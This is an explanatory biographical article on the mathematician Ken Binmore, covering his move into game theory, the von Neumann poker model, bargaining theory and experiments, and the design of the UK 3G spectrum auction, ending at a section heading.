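# Ken Binmore: from mathematics to game theory and moral philosophy

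## From pure mathematics to game theory at the LSE

Ken Binmore (born 1940) is an English mathematician who turned to economics in mid-career and later to moral philosophy. He has held chairs at the London School of Economics (LSE), the University of Michigan and University College London. The British public heard of him in 2000, when he led the team that designed the government's auction of mobile phone licences. Economists know him for his work on bargaining and the experiments he used to test it, and philosophers know him for a theory of fairness. All this work rests on game theory, a branch of mathematics that he took up while teaching at the LSE.

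### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result for each participant also depends on what the others do. Two examples from Binmore's *Game Theory* (2007) are drivers in heavy traffic, and a firm and a union negotiating next year's wage. A strategy is a full plan of what a player will do at every point where a choice might arise. A payoff is a number showing how much a player wants an outcome, whatever the player's reasons for wanting it.

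Payoffs need not be sums of money. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded the subject, measured how much people want something by the risk they will take to get it. If the worst outcome Alice could face has a value of 0 and the best a value of 100, we can find the value of a date with Bob by offering her lottery tickets whose only prizes are those two outcomes. If she will give up the date only for a ticket with at least a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome, the date is worth 75 to her.

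Matching Pennies is the first game in Binmore's book. Alice and Bob each show a coin; Alice wins if the faces match and Bob wins if they differ. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the two payoffs always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, one of pure conflict. A Nash equilibrium, named after the American mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Matching Pennies has none if the players simply pick a face. If Alice settles on heads, Bob does best with tails, which gives Alice a reason to switch to tails, and so on. The equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with equal chances. Alice then wins half the time whichever face she shows, so she cannot gain by changing her plan, and neither can Bob. Finding the point where a player is indifferent between two choices also solves simple forms of poker.

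### Imperial College and the move to the LSE

Binmore went to college to study chemical engineering. In a 2011 interview with Mihailov, Uszkai and Vică, *Economists in Particular Desperately Need to Learn from Philosophy* (2012), he recalled telling his tutor after a week or so that the courses were dull but would presumably improve. The tutor said they would not and encouraged him to switch to mathematics. He took a first-class degree at Imperial College London and then looked for work in operational research, the use of mathematics to plan the activities of large organisations. At an interview with an oil company, he watched a senior manager turn servile on the telephone. He decided he had no capacity for subordination himself and stayed in the university for a PhD in mathematical analysis.

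Analysis is the part of pure mathematics that deals with limits, continuity and infinite sequences and series, and it supplies the proofs behind calculus. Binmore describes his thesis as real analysis, which deals with functions of ordinary numbers. Biggs, who became professor of mathematics at the LSE in 1988 and later wrote a short history of mathematics there, remembers him as a complex analyst, a specialist in functions of numbers that include the square root of minus one.

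Cambridge University Press published his textbooks in the field: *Mathematical Analysis: A Straightforward Approach* in 1977 and the two volumes of *Foundations of Analysis*, one on logic, sets and numbers and the other on topology, in 1980. (A calculus text with Joan Davies followed in 2002.) He regretted having missed the foundations of mathematics as an undergraduate, and says he wrote his book on them as much to instruct himself as anyone else. In the interview he mentions these books before he discusses the LSE, but he had been there for years when they appeared.

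The LSE had only recently decided it wanted pure mathematicians. According to Biggs, the minutes of its Academic Board for 26 May 1965 gave the reasons: social scientists were using more mathematics every year, and the traditional mathematics degree, which included a lot of physics, was a poor preparation for statistics, operational research or econometrics. The new degree included economics and statistics in place of the mechanics and theoretical physics taught elsewhere. Cyril Offord came from Birkbeck College as the first professor, and by the early 1970s the group had six members.

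Binmore joined the LSE as a lecturer in 1969 and took the chair in 1975, when Offord's successor, Anatole Beck, went back to the United States. The staff list in LSE's *Calendar 1969-70* confirms the first date and places him in a Department of Statistics that included computing, demography, mathematics and operational research. This helps explain why, by his own account, the LSE hired him chiefly for two papers in statistics, a subject that didn't interest him.

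Binmore says he studied game theory because at the LSE he had to find mathematics that economists and other social scientists could use. He began with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 treatise by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and believes he is probably the only person to have read it all.

### The poker model

According to Harford (2006), in *The poker machine*, von Neumann tried in the late 1920s to work out the correct way to play poker. Binmore had played the game and knew that good players bluff a lot, but he did not believe it could be right to bluff as much as von Neumann claimed.

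The model reduces poker to a single round of betting. Alice and Bob each put 1 unit into the pot and receive a hand, a number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely. Neither sees the other's hand. Alice moves first. If she checks, they compare hands at once and the higher hand takes the pot of 2. If she bets, she adds 2 units, and Bob must fold or call. If he folds, Alice takes the pot. If he calls, he also adds 2 units, and the higher hand takes the pot.

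Chris Ferguson, a professional poker player, and Thomas Ferguson, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, give a short derivation of the solution. In the version that Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, present, Alice bets with hands below some number a and above some number b, and checks in between, while Bob calls with hands above c. At each of these borders the player must be indifferent between the two choices. Treating the money already in the pot as belonging to nobody, this gives three equations:

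- Bob, holding c, gets 0 if he folds. If he calls, he wins 4 when Alice is bluffing and loses 2 when she is not. So 4a − 2(1 − b) = 0.
- Alice, holding a, wins 2a on average by checking, since Bob's hand is lower with probability a. By betting she wins 2 if he folds and loses 2 if he calls. So 2c − 2(1 − c) = 2a.
- Alice, holding b, wins 2b on average by checking. By betting she wins 2 if Bob folds, wins 4 if he calls with a hand between c and b, and loses 2 if he calls with a better one. So 2c + 4(b − c) − 2(1 − b) = 2b, which reduces to 2b − c = 1.

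The solution is a = 1/9, b = 7/9 and c = 5/9. Alice bets with the best two ninths of her hands and the worst ninth, and Bob calls with his best four ninths. One bet in three is therefore a bluff. Bob risks 2 to win 4 when he calls with a borderline hand, so he breaks even at that rate of bluffing.

Surprisingly, Alice bluffs with her worst hands, whereas a cautious amateur would bluff with middling ones. Putting the three numbers back into the equations shows what each choice earns her.

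| Alice's hand | Average return from checking | Average return from betting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/9 | bet |
| 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | either |
| 1/3 | 6/9 | 2/9 | check |
| 5/9 | 10/9 | 2/9 | check |
| 7/9 | 14/9 | 14/9 | either |
| 1 | 18/9 | 26/9 | bet |

Alice's return from betting is the same for every hand up to 5/9. Bob calls only with hands that beat hers, so all she can win is the pot when he folds, and he folds equally often whether she holds 0 or 1/3. Her return from checking, however, rises with her hand. If she checks with 1/3, she wins a third of the comparisons without staking any more, and she gives up those wins if she bets. She gives up nothing by bluffing with 0, because that hand never wins a comparison.

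The choice of bluffing hands depends on the free comparison, which is missing from an earlier model by the French mathematician Émile Borel. In Borel's game, a first player who does not bet must fold. A folded hand earns nothing whether it is poor or middling, so the player can bluff with any of the weak hands. Ferguson and Ferguson find a slight advantage in bluffing with the best of them, because these profit if the opponent mistakenly calls too often.

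The size of the bet also matters. Binmore sets the raise at 1 in *Game Theory*. By the general formulas in Ferguson and Ferguson's paper, Alice then bluffs with the worst tenth of her hands and bets in earnest with the best three tenths, so bluffs make up a quarter of her bets instead of a third. If the size is fixed before play, Alice does best with a bet equal to the pot, which earns her an average of a ninth of a unit per game.

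Binmore could not fully follow von Neumann's proof. He told Mihailov and colleagues that he found another argument he could understand, and that this "sold" him on game theory. The argument is "right at the end" of his textbook *Fun and Games* (1992). Von Neumann had solved a version with a finite number of hands and then let that number grow without limit, which is less direct than using the three equations above.

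In *Game Theory* Binmore avoids the limit by using a deck of three cards, the King, Queen and Jack of hearts, with a raise of 1. He first rules out every choice that is clearly worse than its alternative. He then has to work out whether Alice should bluff with the Jack and whether Bob should call with the Queen. When Bob calls with the Queen he stands to win 3 or lose 1, so he is indifferent between calling and folding if Alice raises with the Jack once for every three times she raises with the King. She always raises with the King, so she should bluff with a third of her Jacks. A similar calculation shows that Bob should call with a third of his Queens.

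Alice has to randomise when there are only three cards, as in Matching Pennies, but with a continuous range of hands she can follow a fixed rule because the deal supplies the randomness. However, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, Norman proves that this equilibrium disappears if the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and offers a solution that involves bluffing at random with low hands.

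The theory lets a player break even against good opponents, but Binmore does not recommend it as a way to get rich. He thinks the great professionals make their money by finding and exploiting other people's mistakes.

### A "failed research program"

An LSE economist told Binmore that he was wasting his time, because game theory was a failed research programme. Binmore concedes that the economist had good reason to think so, since von Neumann "only treated two-person zero-sum games". In such a game, a player can look for the strategy with the best guaranteed average result and ignore what the opponent is thinking. Few economic interactions are like this, because buyers and sellers usually both gain from a trade. The method also does not help two drivers who need to keep to the same side of the road, because the right choice for each depends on what the other does.

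"Only" is a little strong. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also wrote at length about coalitions among several players, and Binmore says he studied that part of the book when economists did not. But economists could not use a theory of coalitions to predict what a firm would do when it acted alone.

Economists could also manage without game theory in the two cases they understood best. In a market with very many traders, no one trader can affect the price. A monopolist faces only a mass of buyers, whom economists represent by a demand curve. The gap in their theory was in markets with a handful of firms, which they call imperfect competition.

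Nash's definition of equilibrium fills that gap because it allows any number of players and does not require their interests to be opposed. Suppose that two firms have no costs and that the price of their product is 12 minus their combined output. If one firm makes 4 units, the other earns most by making 4 as well, so 4 each is a Nash equilibrium, with a price of 4 and a profit of 16 for each firm. If they held output down to 3 each, they would earn 18 apiece, but either firm could then earn 20.25 by raising its own output to 4.5. The equilibrium price is therefore below the monopoly price of 6 but above zero.

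The French economist Augustin Cournot had described this kind of equilibrium for two firms in 1838, which counts against Binmore's remark that imperfect competition "was not really studied" before game theory. His narrower claim that Nash reinvented Cournot's idea in a form economists could use is more convincing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's treatment of risk also helped, since a firm seldom knows what its rivals will do.

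Binmore recalls mentioning Nash to economists at the LSE who had never heard of him, and dates this to "1965 or earlier" from some old lecture notes. That date cannot be right for the LSE, because the mathematics group was still a proposal in May 1965 and Binmore arrived four years later. The notes may come from an earlier post, or he may have misremembered the date by several years. A conversation in the early 1970s would fit the other records.

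He also says that students liked his game theory course so much that it "basically rescued the mathematics department". Biggs, however, remembers Mathematical Methods as the course that drew students from other disciplines, and says that the number studying serious mathematics stayed small. The group gained half a post in twenty years. Biggs credits its survival to a review in 1987, by which time Binmore was moving towards economics. Binmore had been publishing papers on game theory, mainly on bargaining, for amusement, and noticed after some years that he had stopped publishing mathematics. He left for Michigan soon afterwards.

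Binmore wrote three textbooks on game theory. In *Fun and Games* he teaches it through stories, with exercises at the end of every chapter. *Playing for Real* (2007) is the full-length university text that followed. In *Game Theory*, part of Oxford University Press's Very Short Introductions series, he uses only toy games and no algebra.

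## Bargaining theory and its test in the laboratory

Binmore's papers on bargaining address an old problem in economics, which is how two people will share the gain from a deal when they could share it in many ways. For years economists said that this depended on "bargaining ability", which they did not define. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) point out in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that even von Neumann and Morgenstern left the answer to psychology.

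In 1950 Nash assumed that two bargainers are fully rational and equally skilled. The deal can then depend only on what each of them wants and what each would get without an agreement.

### Nash's solution

Let x and y be the two players' payoffs from an agreement, and a and b their payoffs if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(x − a)(y − b).

Suppose Alice and Bob have £100 to share, and each payoff is an amount of money. Let x be Alice's share in pounds. If neither gets anything without a deal, the product of their gains is x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50. If Alice would get £20 without a deal and Bob nothing, the product is (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. Alice then gets her £20 plus half of the remaining £80.

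Since payoffs measure the risks a player will take, a cautious player gets less. Suppose Alice's payoff equals her money and Bob's is the square root of his, so that he values a certain £25 as much as an even chance of £100. If Alice takes £x of £100, the product of their payoffs is x√(100 − x), which is largest when she takes about £67.

Nash derived the product formula from four conditions, which no other formula meets. The players do not pass up a deal that both would prefer. Players in identical positions get identical payoffs. The units used to measure payoffs make no difference. Ruling out agreements that the players would not have chosen does not change their choice.

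The conditions don't specify who speaks first or what happens after a refusal. Nash thought that economists should also model bargaining as a game with definite moves and look for its equilibria, and Binmore took up this approach. He and his co-authors explain in the 1989 survey that the formula is easy to apply, but that an economist needs a model of the moves to know when it applies and what values to give a and b.

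### Offers and counter-offers

The Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining in 1982. Alice proposes how to divide a sum of 1 with Bob. Bob either accepts or refuses and makes his own proposal one period later, and they can keep taking turns indefinitely. Each period of delay multiplies the value of any share by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1. With d = 0.9, a pound next period is worth 90p now.

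Nash equilibrium alone allows any division. For example, if Alice plans to hold out for 0.8 for ever, Bob can do no better than take 0.2. The German economist Reinhard Selten had proposed a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to be in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they never reach. This rules out threats a player would not want to carry out.

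Binmore's LSE colleagues Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that only one division passes the test. Let M be the most that the proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the least.

- If Bob refuses, he becomes the proposer and gets at most M a period later, which is worth dM now. He will accept anything above dM, so Alice can be sure of 1 − dM. Therefore m is at least 1 − dM.
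- By refusing, Bob can be sure of at least dm, so Alice cannot get more than 1 − dm. Therefore M is at most 1 − dm.

Together these imply that M − m is no greater than d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal, and the proposer gets 1/(1 + d). If d = 0.9, Alice asks for about 0.526 and Bob accepts 0.474 at once.

Binmore's own method was to stop the bargaining after a fixed number of offers, work backwards from the last one, and then let the number grow. With one offer, the proposer takes everything. With two, Bob can refuse the first offer and take the whole sum a period later, so Alice has to give him d and keeps 1 − d. With three, she keeps 1 − d + d². For d = 0.9, her share is 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 and so on, alternating above and below 0.526 and getting closer to it each time. The method also works when the players' impatience changes over time, which Rubinstein's conditions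 exclude.

Alice's small advantage comes from the delay Bob would suffer by refusing, and it disappears as the delay gets shorter. If d is 0.9 for a wait of one day, it is about 0.949 for half a day and 0.996 for an hour, so the first proposer's share falls from 0.526 to 0.513 and then to 0.501. If one player is more patient, that player still gets the larger share as the delay approaches zero. For example, Alice gets two thirds in this limit when Bob discounts the future at twice her rate.

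Half each is also Nash's answer for two players who value money alike. Binmore showed that this is no coincidence, in papers that circulated in the early 1980s and appeared in 1987 in *The Economics of Bargaining*, a collection he edited with the economist Partha Dasgupta. In equilibrium each player offers the other exactly what waiting is worth to them. Each player's payoff from the other's proposal is therefore d times the payoff from their own. If we multiply the two players' payoffs under each proposal, d appears once in each product, so the products are equal. As d approaches 1, the two proposals converge on the agreement with the largest product, because they lie on either side of it.

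If Bob is cautious, with the square-root payoff, and d = 0.9, for example, Alice proposes to take 70.1 per cent of the money and Bob would propose to give her 63.1 per cent. When d = 0.99, the figures are 67.0 and 66.3 per cent, both closer to the two thirds that Nash's formula gives.

### What counts as disagreement

To use Nash's formula, an economist has to decide what a and b stand for. In wage bargaining, they could be what the two sides live on during a strike, or what they would earn if they parted for good. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared a model in which the players are impatient with one in which the talks may break down for good after any refusal. Each model has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, which approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but the two solutions use different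 payoffs. In the first model, a and b are what the players get while the dispute lasts. In the second, they are what the players get after a breakdown, and the payoffs must reflect attitudes to risk.

An outside option is a deal that a player can get elsewhere by leaving the negotiation. Economists commonly used outside options as the disagreement payoffs a and b in Nash's formula. Suppose a worker and a firm produce £1,000 a week together, earn nothing during a dispute and are equally patient. The worker could earn £400 in another job. With £400 as the worker's disagreement payoff, Nash's formula gives a wage of £700. But if the worker can expect £500 by continuing to bargain, the firm can ignore a threat to leave for £400, and the wage is £500. If the other job pays £600, the firm has to match it, and the wage is £600. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton proved that an outside option sets a minimum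 for what a player will accept and otherwise has no effect.

This depends on when players can leave. In the proof, they can leave only after refusing an offer themselves, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Shaked found that if players can leave as soon as the other side refuses, as they might by hanging up a telephone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them a "final offer" is believable. The basic model is also fragile. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and d is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and his co-authors mention both problems in the survey, and reply to the second that people usually notice small differences in money more readily than small differences in delay.

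### Selten's news and the 1985 experiment

In *Economists in Particular Desperately Need to Learn from Philosophy*, Binmore recalls inviting Selten to London and learning about the Ultimatum Game from him during an afternoon in the LSE bar. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The game is Rubinstein's model with only one offer. A responder who cares only about money should accept even the smallest coin, so the proposer should offer no more than that.

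Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze had tried this in Cologne and published the results in 1982. Their proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and the most common offer was half. When the same people played again a week later, the average offer fell only to 32 per cent, and responders rejected several of the low offers.

Binmore wondered whether people would behave differently once they understood the game. In *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory* (1985), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton added a second round to the game. Player 1 proposed a division of 100p. If player 2 refused, the sum shrank to 25p and player 2 made a final proposal. In theory, player 2 could then take nearly all of the 25p, so player 1 should offer about 25p in the first round and keep about 75p.

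First-time players did not do this. Their most common opening proposal was an equal split. The experimenters then invited those who had been player 2 to play again as player 1, and the most common opening demand was close to 75p. Playing once as player 2 had apparently been enough to show people the strength of the opening position.

Critics, including the economist Richard Thaler, objected to the instructions, which came close to asking for the predicted result by telling subjects they would be "doing us a favour" if they tried to maximise their winnings. However, the first-time players had read the same request and most of them still offered far more than 25p, so it cannot by itself explain the change between the two games. It may have made the change larger, by making people who had seen the profitable move feel free to make it. The second game also had no real player 2, so nobody could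 refuse a demand for 75p.

In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel repeated the two-round game at Princeton and also found that players did not simply split the money equally. They then tried longer games, choosing the sums so that the opening offer should always be about $1.25 out of $5.

| Rounds | Sum available in each round | Predicted opening offer | Typical opening offer |
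|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5, $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $5, $2.50, $1.25 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $5, $1.70, $0.58, $0.20, $0.07 | $1.25 | $1.70 |

Players offered roughly what was available in the second round, as if they looked only one step ahead. The theory requires no more than that in a two-round game, so the 1985 experiment could not show whether people reason backwards through a longer one.

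Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth found a deeper problem in 1989. In their experiment players refused 16 per cent of opening offers, and after about four fifths of these refusals they asked for less money than they had just turned down. Even an inexperienced player who wanted only money would not do that.

### The outside-option experiment

Binmore's group had more success with outside options. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) had pairs of players bargain over £7, with an outside option for player 2 of £0, £2 or £4. The conventional prediction treats the outside option as a disagreement payoff, so player 2 should get £3.50, £4.50 and £5.50 respectively. The strategic prediction is that the option matters only when a player would leave to take it, so player 2 should get about £3.50, about £3.50 and £4. Agreements stayed near an equal split when the option was £2 and moved towards £4 for player 2 when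 it was £4. Binmore and colleagues concluded that the strategic prediction did well against the conventional one.

This is good evidence against the conventional use of Nash's formula, but weaker evidence that the players were calculating, because a rule of thumb such as "share equally, unless someone would then walk out" leads to nearly the same deals.

In the same interview, Binmore recalls that economists were hostile to both his theory and his experiments, though this is only his account. He says the *American Economic Review* published the 1985 results only "with great difficulty". When he gave a talk at the University of Chicago on how players settle on one equilibrium when a game has several, Milton Friedman was among the hostile questioners, and the questions turned from Binmore's paper to what the audience thought good economics was. At a later talk there, on an experiment, someone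 stood up and asked whether he did not know that economics is not an experimental science. He now says that economics "isn't a science at all" if it is not an experimental one, but he had no answer at the time.

### The dispute over inequity aversion

By the late 1990s experiments had become respectable, and the argument had moved on to what they showed. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike inequality, especially when they are the ones with less. In their model, a player who gets x while the other gets y has a payoff of

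- x − α(y − x) when behind, and
- x − β(x − y) when ahead.

The numbers α and β measure how much the player minds each kind of inequality, and β is never larger than α. In the Ultimatum Game, a responder offered a share s of the money gets s − α(1 − 2s) by accepting and 0 by refusing, so the smallest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α). Fehr and Schmidt suggested a rough distribution of α in the population.

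| α | Proportion of people | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

Even a selfish proposer should make generous offers to such a population. An offer of a quarter is accepted six times in ten, so the proposer keeps 0.45 of the money on average. An offer of a third is accepted nine times in ten and earns 0.60 on average, while an offer of 44 per cent is always accepted but earns only 0.56. The best offer is therefore a third, which is close to what experimenters see.

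Fehr and Schmidt used the same distribution to explain other games, including some in which people behave selfishly. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study to argue that the field needed stricter standards. They contended that the data did not support the claims made for the theory, and that Fehr and Schmidt had been too free in choosing the numbers and the experiments to compare them with.

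The algebra supports part of this criticism. With the distribution in the table, every proposer with β between 0 and about 0.23 should offer a third, and every proposer with β above 0.5 should offer half. Offers therefore show only which range a person's β is in. Fehr and Schmidt set it at 0.6 for 40 per cent of people, but 0.8 would fit the same offers. The choice changes the model's predictions in other games. Suppose members of a group can pay into a common fund, and each pound paid in returns 30p to every member. In the model, anyone with β below 0.7 should pay nothing, so nobody contributes if the 40 per cent have a β of 0.6, but some people might if it is 0.8.

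Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in a reply. They said they had offered the distribution as a rough calibration, not a precise estimate, to see whether one simple model could account for both fair and selfish behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the 1999 paper, but it also limits how much the model can predict. Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis wrote a second reply. In a rejoinder under the same title as their article, Binmore and Shaked said that their opponents had disputed none of their factual statements in either reply and had therefore conceded them. But people can argue about how to interpret facts without accepting all of them.

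The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Fehr and Schmidt change what the players want and then look for equilibria in the usual way. Binmore calls it a "myth" that economists think people care only about money. They disagree about whether a dislike of inequality is a fixed part of people's preferences, or whether fair offers are habits that people bring into the laboratory and can unlearn.

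### Does experience change how people play?

Binmore collected his bargaining experiments in *Does Game Theory Work?* (2007). He claims that game theory predicts well only when the game is simple, the rewards are adequate and the players have enough time to learn by trial and error. If so, the behavior of the first-time players in the 1985 experiment doesn't count against the theory, but experienced players should come close to equilibrium.

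People play as game theory predicts in some games but not in others. In 1991 Roth and three colleagues reported experiments in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo in which people played ten rounds of one of two games. In one game nine buyers competed for a single item, and within a few rounds the seller was getting almost everything, as the theory predicts. In the other, the Ultimatum Game, offers stayed far above the minimum in all four cities.

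Binmore, John Gale and Larry Samuelson offered an explanation in 1995. A responder who refuses a tiny offer loses almost nothing, so they have little reason to learn to accept it. A proposer whose offer is refused loses a lot and quickly learns to offer more. In their model of learning, play can therefore settle at a substantial offer, even though everyone wants only money. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because the proposer is right to expect a refusal of anything less, but it is not subgame-perfect.

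The responders' behaviour over time is harder to reconcile with this. In 2011, David Cooper and Glenn Dutcher pooled data from several repeated Ultimatum Game experiments. With experience, responders became more willing to accept offers above about a fifth of the money, but less willing to accept smaller ones. If they were slowly learning to take whatever they could get, they should have become more willing to accept the smallest offers too.

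Binmore has also published evidence against the theory. In 2002 he, Shaked, Samuelson and two other colleagues compared two-round bargaining games with one-round games that matched their final round. People who reason backwards should treat the final round the same way whether or not another round came before it, even if they care about fairness. The players systematically treated it differently, which neither selfishness nor a fixed dislike of inequality can explain.

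In 1993 Binmore, Joseph Swierzbinski and others published an experiment on a game with many equilibria. Subjects first practised against computer opponents programmed to steer different groups towards different divisions, and then played one another. Groups moved away from divisions that were not equilibria and settled close to ones that were, but different groups settled in different places. When the experimenters asked them afterwards what would be fair, subjects tended to name a division close to the one their own group had reached.

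## Michigan, UCL, the ELSE centre and the telecom auction

Biggs recalls that by 1986 or 1987 Binmore wanted a formal post in economics. Binmore had already chaired the LSE's economic theory workshop for ten years, according to Bookmate's short biography of him.

In *Economists in Particular Desperately Need to Learn from Philosophy*, Binmore recalls asking for a transfer to the economics department. The chairman refused because the department already had Binmore's services for free. Binmore looked for a job in the United States and was surprised to find that economists there knew his work from unpublished papers. Several universities made him offers. The LSE chairman then asked him to stay, but by then he had an American offer at three times the salary.

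Binmore went to the University of Michigan as a professor of economics and directed the Michigan Economic Laboratory for five years. The dates are unconfirmed. Biggs took up the LSE's new chair of mathematics in 1988, so Binmore had probably left the LSE by about then, and he was back in London by 1995. Bookmate and Econ Journal Watch's *Ken Binmore* also list a post at the University of Pennsylvania, without dates.

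### The ELSE centre

When Binmore returned to Britain, the LSE offered him a job, but University College London (UCL) offered better terms. He says he left America partly because he did not want to be in charge of anything. But British professors now had to raise money, so he bid for a government-funded research centre and won about £5 million against "very fierce competition". The Centre for Economic Learning and Social Evolution (ELSE) opened at UCL in 1995, funded by the Economic and Social Research Council. Some accounts call him one of several founding directors but do not name the others.

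Binmore remembers a staff of about twelve economists, about six psychologists and one anthropologist. The mixture was partly tactical, since a bid had little chance unless it crossed disciplines, so he telephoned some psychologists to ask if they wanted to join. They turned out to be very good, and the two groups ran experiments together.

The centre's subjects were varied. EconPapers' list *ELSE working papers* includes work by Henry Plotkin on the evolution of intelligence and culture, and by Alistair and David Ulph on global warming. The research index IDEAS lists several papers on learning and imitation, and one by Binmore and Samuelson on equilibrium selection, or how players settle on one of several equilibria. These last two topics follow from Binmore's bargaining experiments, which had left open how people learn to play an equilibrium.

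To get the grant renewed, the centre had to show that it could earn money from industry. Binmore expected to win a contract to redesign the electricity market for England and Wales, and was astonished to lose it to consulting firms. ELSE did win the contract for the mobile phone auction, which he had never expected. The government later renewed the centre's funding twice, each time for about five years, as he recalls, which he calls "most unusual".

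### The problem of attracting bidders

In 1997 four companies ran mobile networks in Britain: Cellnet, One2One, Orange and Vodafone. The government planned to license radio frequencies for third-generation (3G) phones, which would have fast internet access. It had awarded the previous licences by comparing business plans, a method known as a beauty contest, and the winners had paid only about £40,000.

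*The Biggest Auction Ever* (Binmore and Klemperer, 2001) gives the advisers' account of what happened next. Binmore and Paul Klemperer, an economist at Oxford, led ELSE's team, which advised the Radiocommunications Agency, the body in charge of civilian frequencies. The team also included Joseph Swierzbinski, who had worked with Binmore on the 1993 bargaining experiment.

The government's main aims were to allocate the licences to the companies that could make best use of them and to promote competition, with revenue last. It could not find out what a licence was worth to a company just by asking, since every company would claim to value it most. In an auction, companies have to back such claims with money.

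Binmore looked in the journals for the theorems he would need and found them "all useless". The theorems dealt with what bidders know about the value of the prize, whereas his problem was to get enough companies to bid. At first the engineers thought there was room for only four licences. The four existing operators already had customers and could reuse their masts, so each would probably win one, and other companies would have little reason to spend money on preparing a bid.

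An ordinary auction with rising bids makes this problem worse. When the American government sold a mobile licence for Los Angeles, the local telephone company, Pacific Bell, advertised that it would not be beaten. It only had to top each bid until its rivals gave up, and it got the licence cheaply.

The team therefore proposed an "Anglo-Dutch" auction. The price would rise until five bidders remained, and each of them would then make a secret bid at or above that price. The four highest bidders would each win a licence and pay the lowest of the four winning bids. A further stage would decide who got which licence. Binmore and Klemperer thought newcomers would have a better chance if the established companies could not see the bids they had to beat.

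When the team tested the design in the laboratory, the licences often went to the wrong bidders in the first trials. The team then doubled the payments for good performance, so that subjects left with an average of £50. The total value of the licences to the winners came within 2 or 3 per cent of the maximum. This fits Binmore's view that game theory works when the rewards are adequate, although the team changed the payments only after a disappointing result.

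The existing operators opposed the design, and one major bidder hired two Nobel prizewinners to find arguments against it. A bidder also commissioned an experiment from a group that included Selten. The group found that the Anglo-Dutch auction did not necessarily attract more newcomers than an alternative in which all winners pay the same price. Binmore and Klemperer reply that newcomers could enter fairly easily in the setting the group tested. The government never had to settle the question, because the engineers then found room for a fifth licence.

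### Five licences and the rules for bidding

The five licences differed in size. The figures in the table come from *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. Paired spectrum has one band for sending and one for receiving.

| Licence | Paired spectrum | Reserve price | Winner | Price paid |
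|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (newcomers only) | 2 × 15 MHz | £0.125bn | TIW | £4.385bn |
| B | 2 × 15 MHz | £0.107bn | Vodafone | £5.964bn |
| C | 2 × 10 MHz | £0.089bn | BT | £4.030bn |
| D | 2 × 10 MHz | £0.089bn | One2One | £4.004bn |
| E | 2 × 10 MHz | £0.089bn | Orange | £4.095bn |

With five licences and four existing operators, at least one newcomer was certain to win. The agency reserved licence A for a newcomer because it feared that newcomers would not want a small licence. A company with more spectrum can spend less on masts, which helps if it is starting without a network. Reserving A probably cost the government money. TIW, a Canadian company backed by Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, won it for £1.6 billion less than Vodafone paid for B, and the bidding showed that BT would have paid more for A than TIW did. Most of the newcomers also bid extensively on the smaller licences, so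 the reservation may not have been necessary.

Now that newcomers had a reason to bid, the team dropped the Anglo-Dutch design and adapted an auction format that the American government had used since 1994. Their version sold all five licences at the same time, through rounds of bidding.

- In the first round, each company bids on one licence.
- In later rounds, a company with the highest bid on a licence has to leave it there. Any other company must raise the bid on a licence of its choice by at least a set percentage, or drop out.
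- Everyone sees all the bids at the end of each round.
- The auction ends when five companies remain. Each gets the licence on which it has the highest bid, at the price it has bid.

Each company could also sit out three rounds without losing its place. No company could win more than one licence, so bidders could not collude by dividing the spectrum among themselves, as some seem to have done in America.

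A company should bid on whichever licence would give it the largest profit at the current price. Suppose it values B at £6 billion and C at £4 billion, and the lowest bids it can make are £4.5 billion and £3 billion. It would gain £1.5 billion from B and £1 billion from C, so it bids on B. If its rivals push B up to £5.2 billion, the gain from B falls to £0.8 billion and the company should switch to C, so competition for the large licences also raises the price of the small ones.

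If the companies bid like this, the licences go to those that value them most. Suppose company 1 wins licence X at price p and company 2 wins licence Y at price q. Let x₁ and y₁ be the values of the two licences to company 1, and x₂ and y₂ their values to company 2. Neither company wants to switch at the final prices, so

- x₁ − p ≥ y₁ − q, and
- y₂ − q ≥ x₂ − p.

If we add these together, the prices cancel and leave x₁ + y₂ ≥ x₂ + y₁, so the companies could not increase the total value by swapping licences. Giving a licence to one of the losers would not help either, because they dropped out when the prices were higher than the licences were worth to them.

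The proof assumes that companies know what the licences are worth to them and can raise the money. Tilman Börgers, another member of the advisory team, later studied the bids with Christian Dustmann and found that companies did not always follow the simple rule. BT's bids looked especially erratic. Binmore and Klemperer suggest that BT may have wanted to make Vodafone pay more for licence B. They still think the result was efficient or very close to it.

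### Seven weeks of bidding

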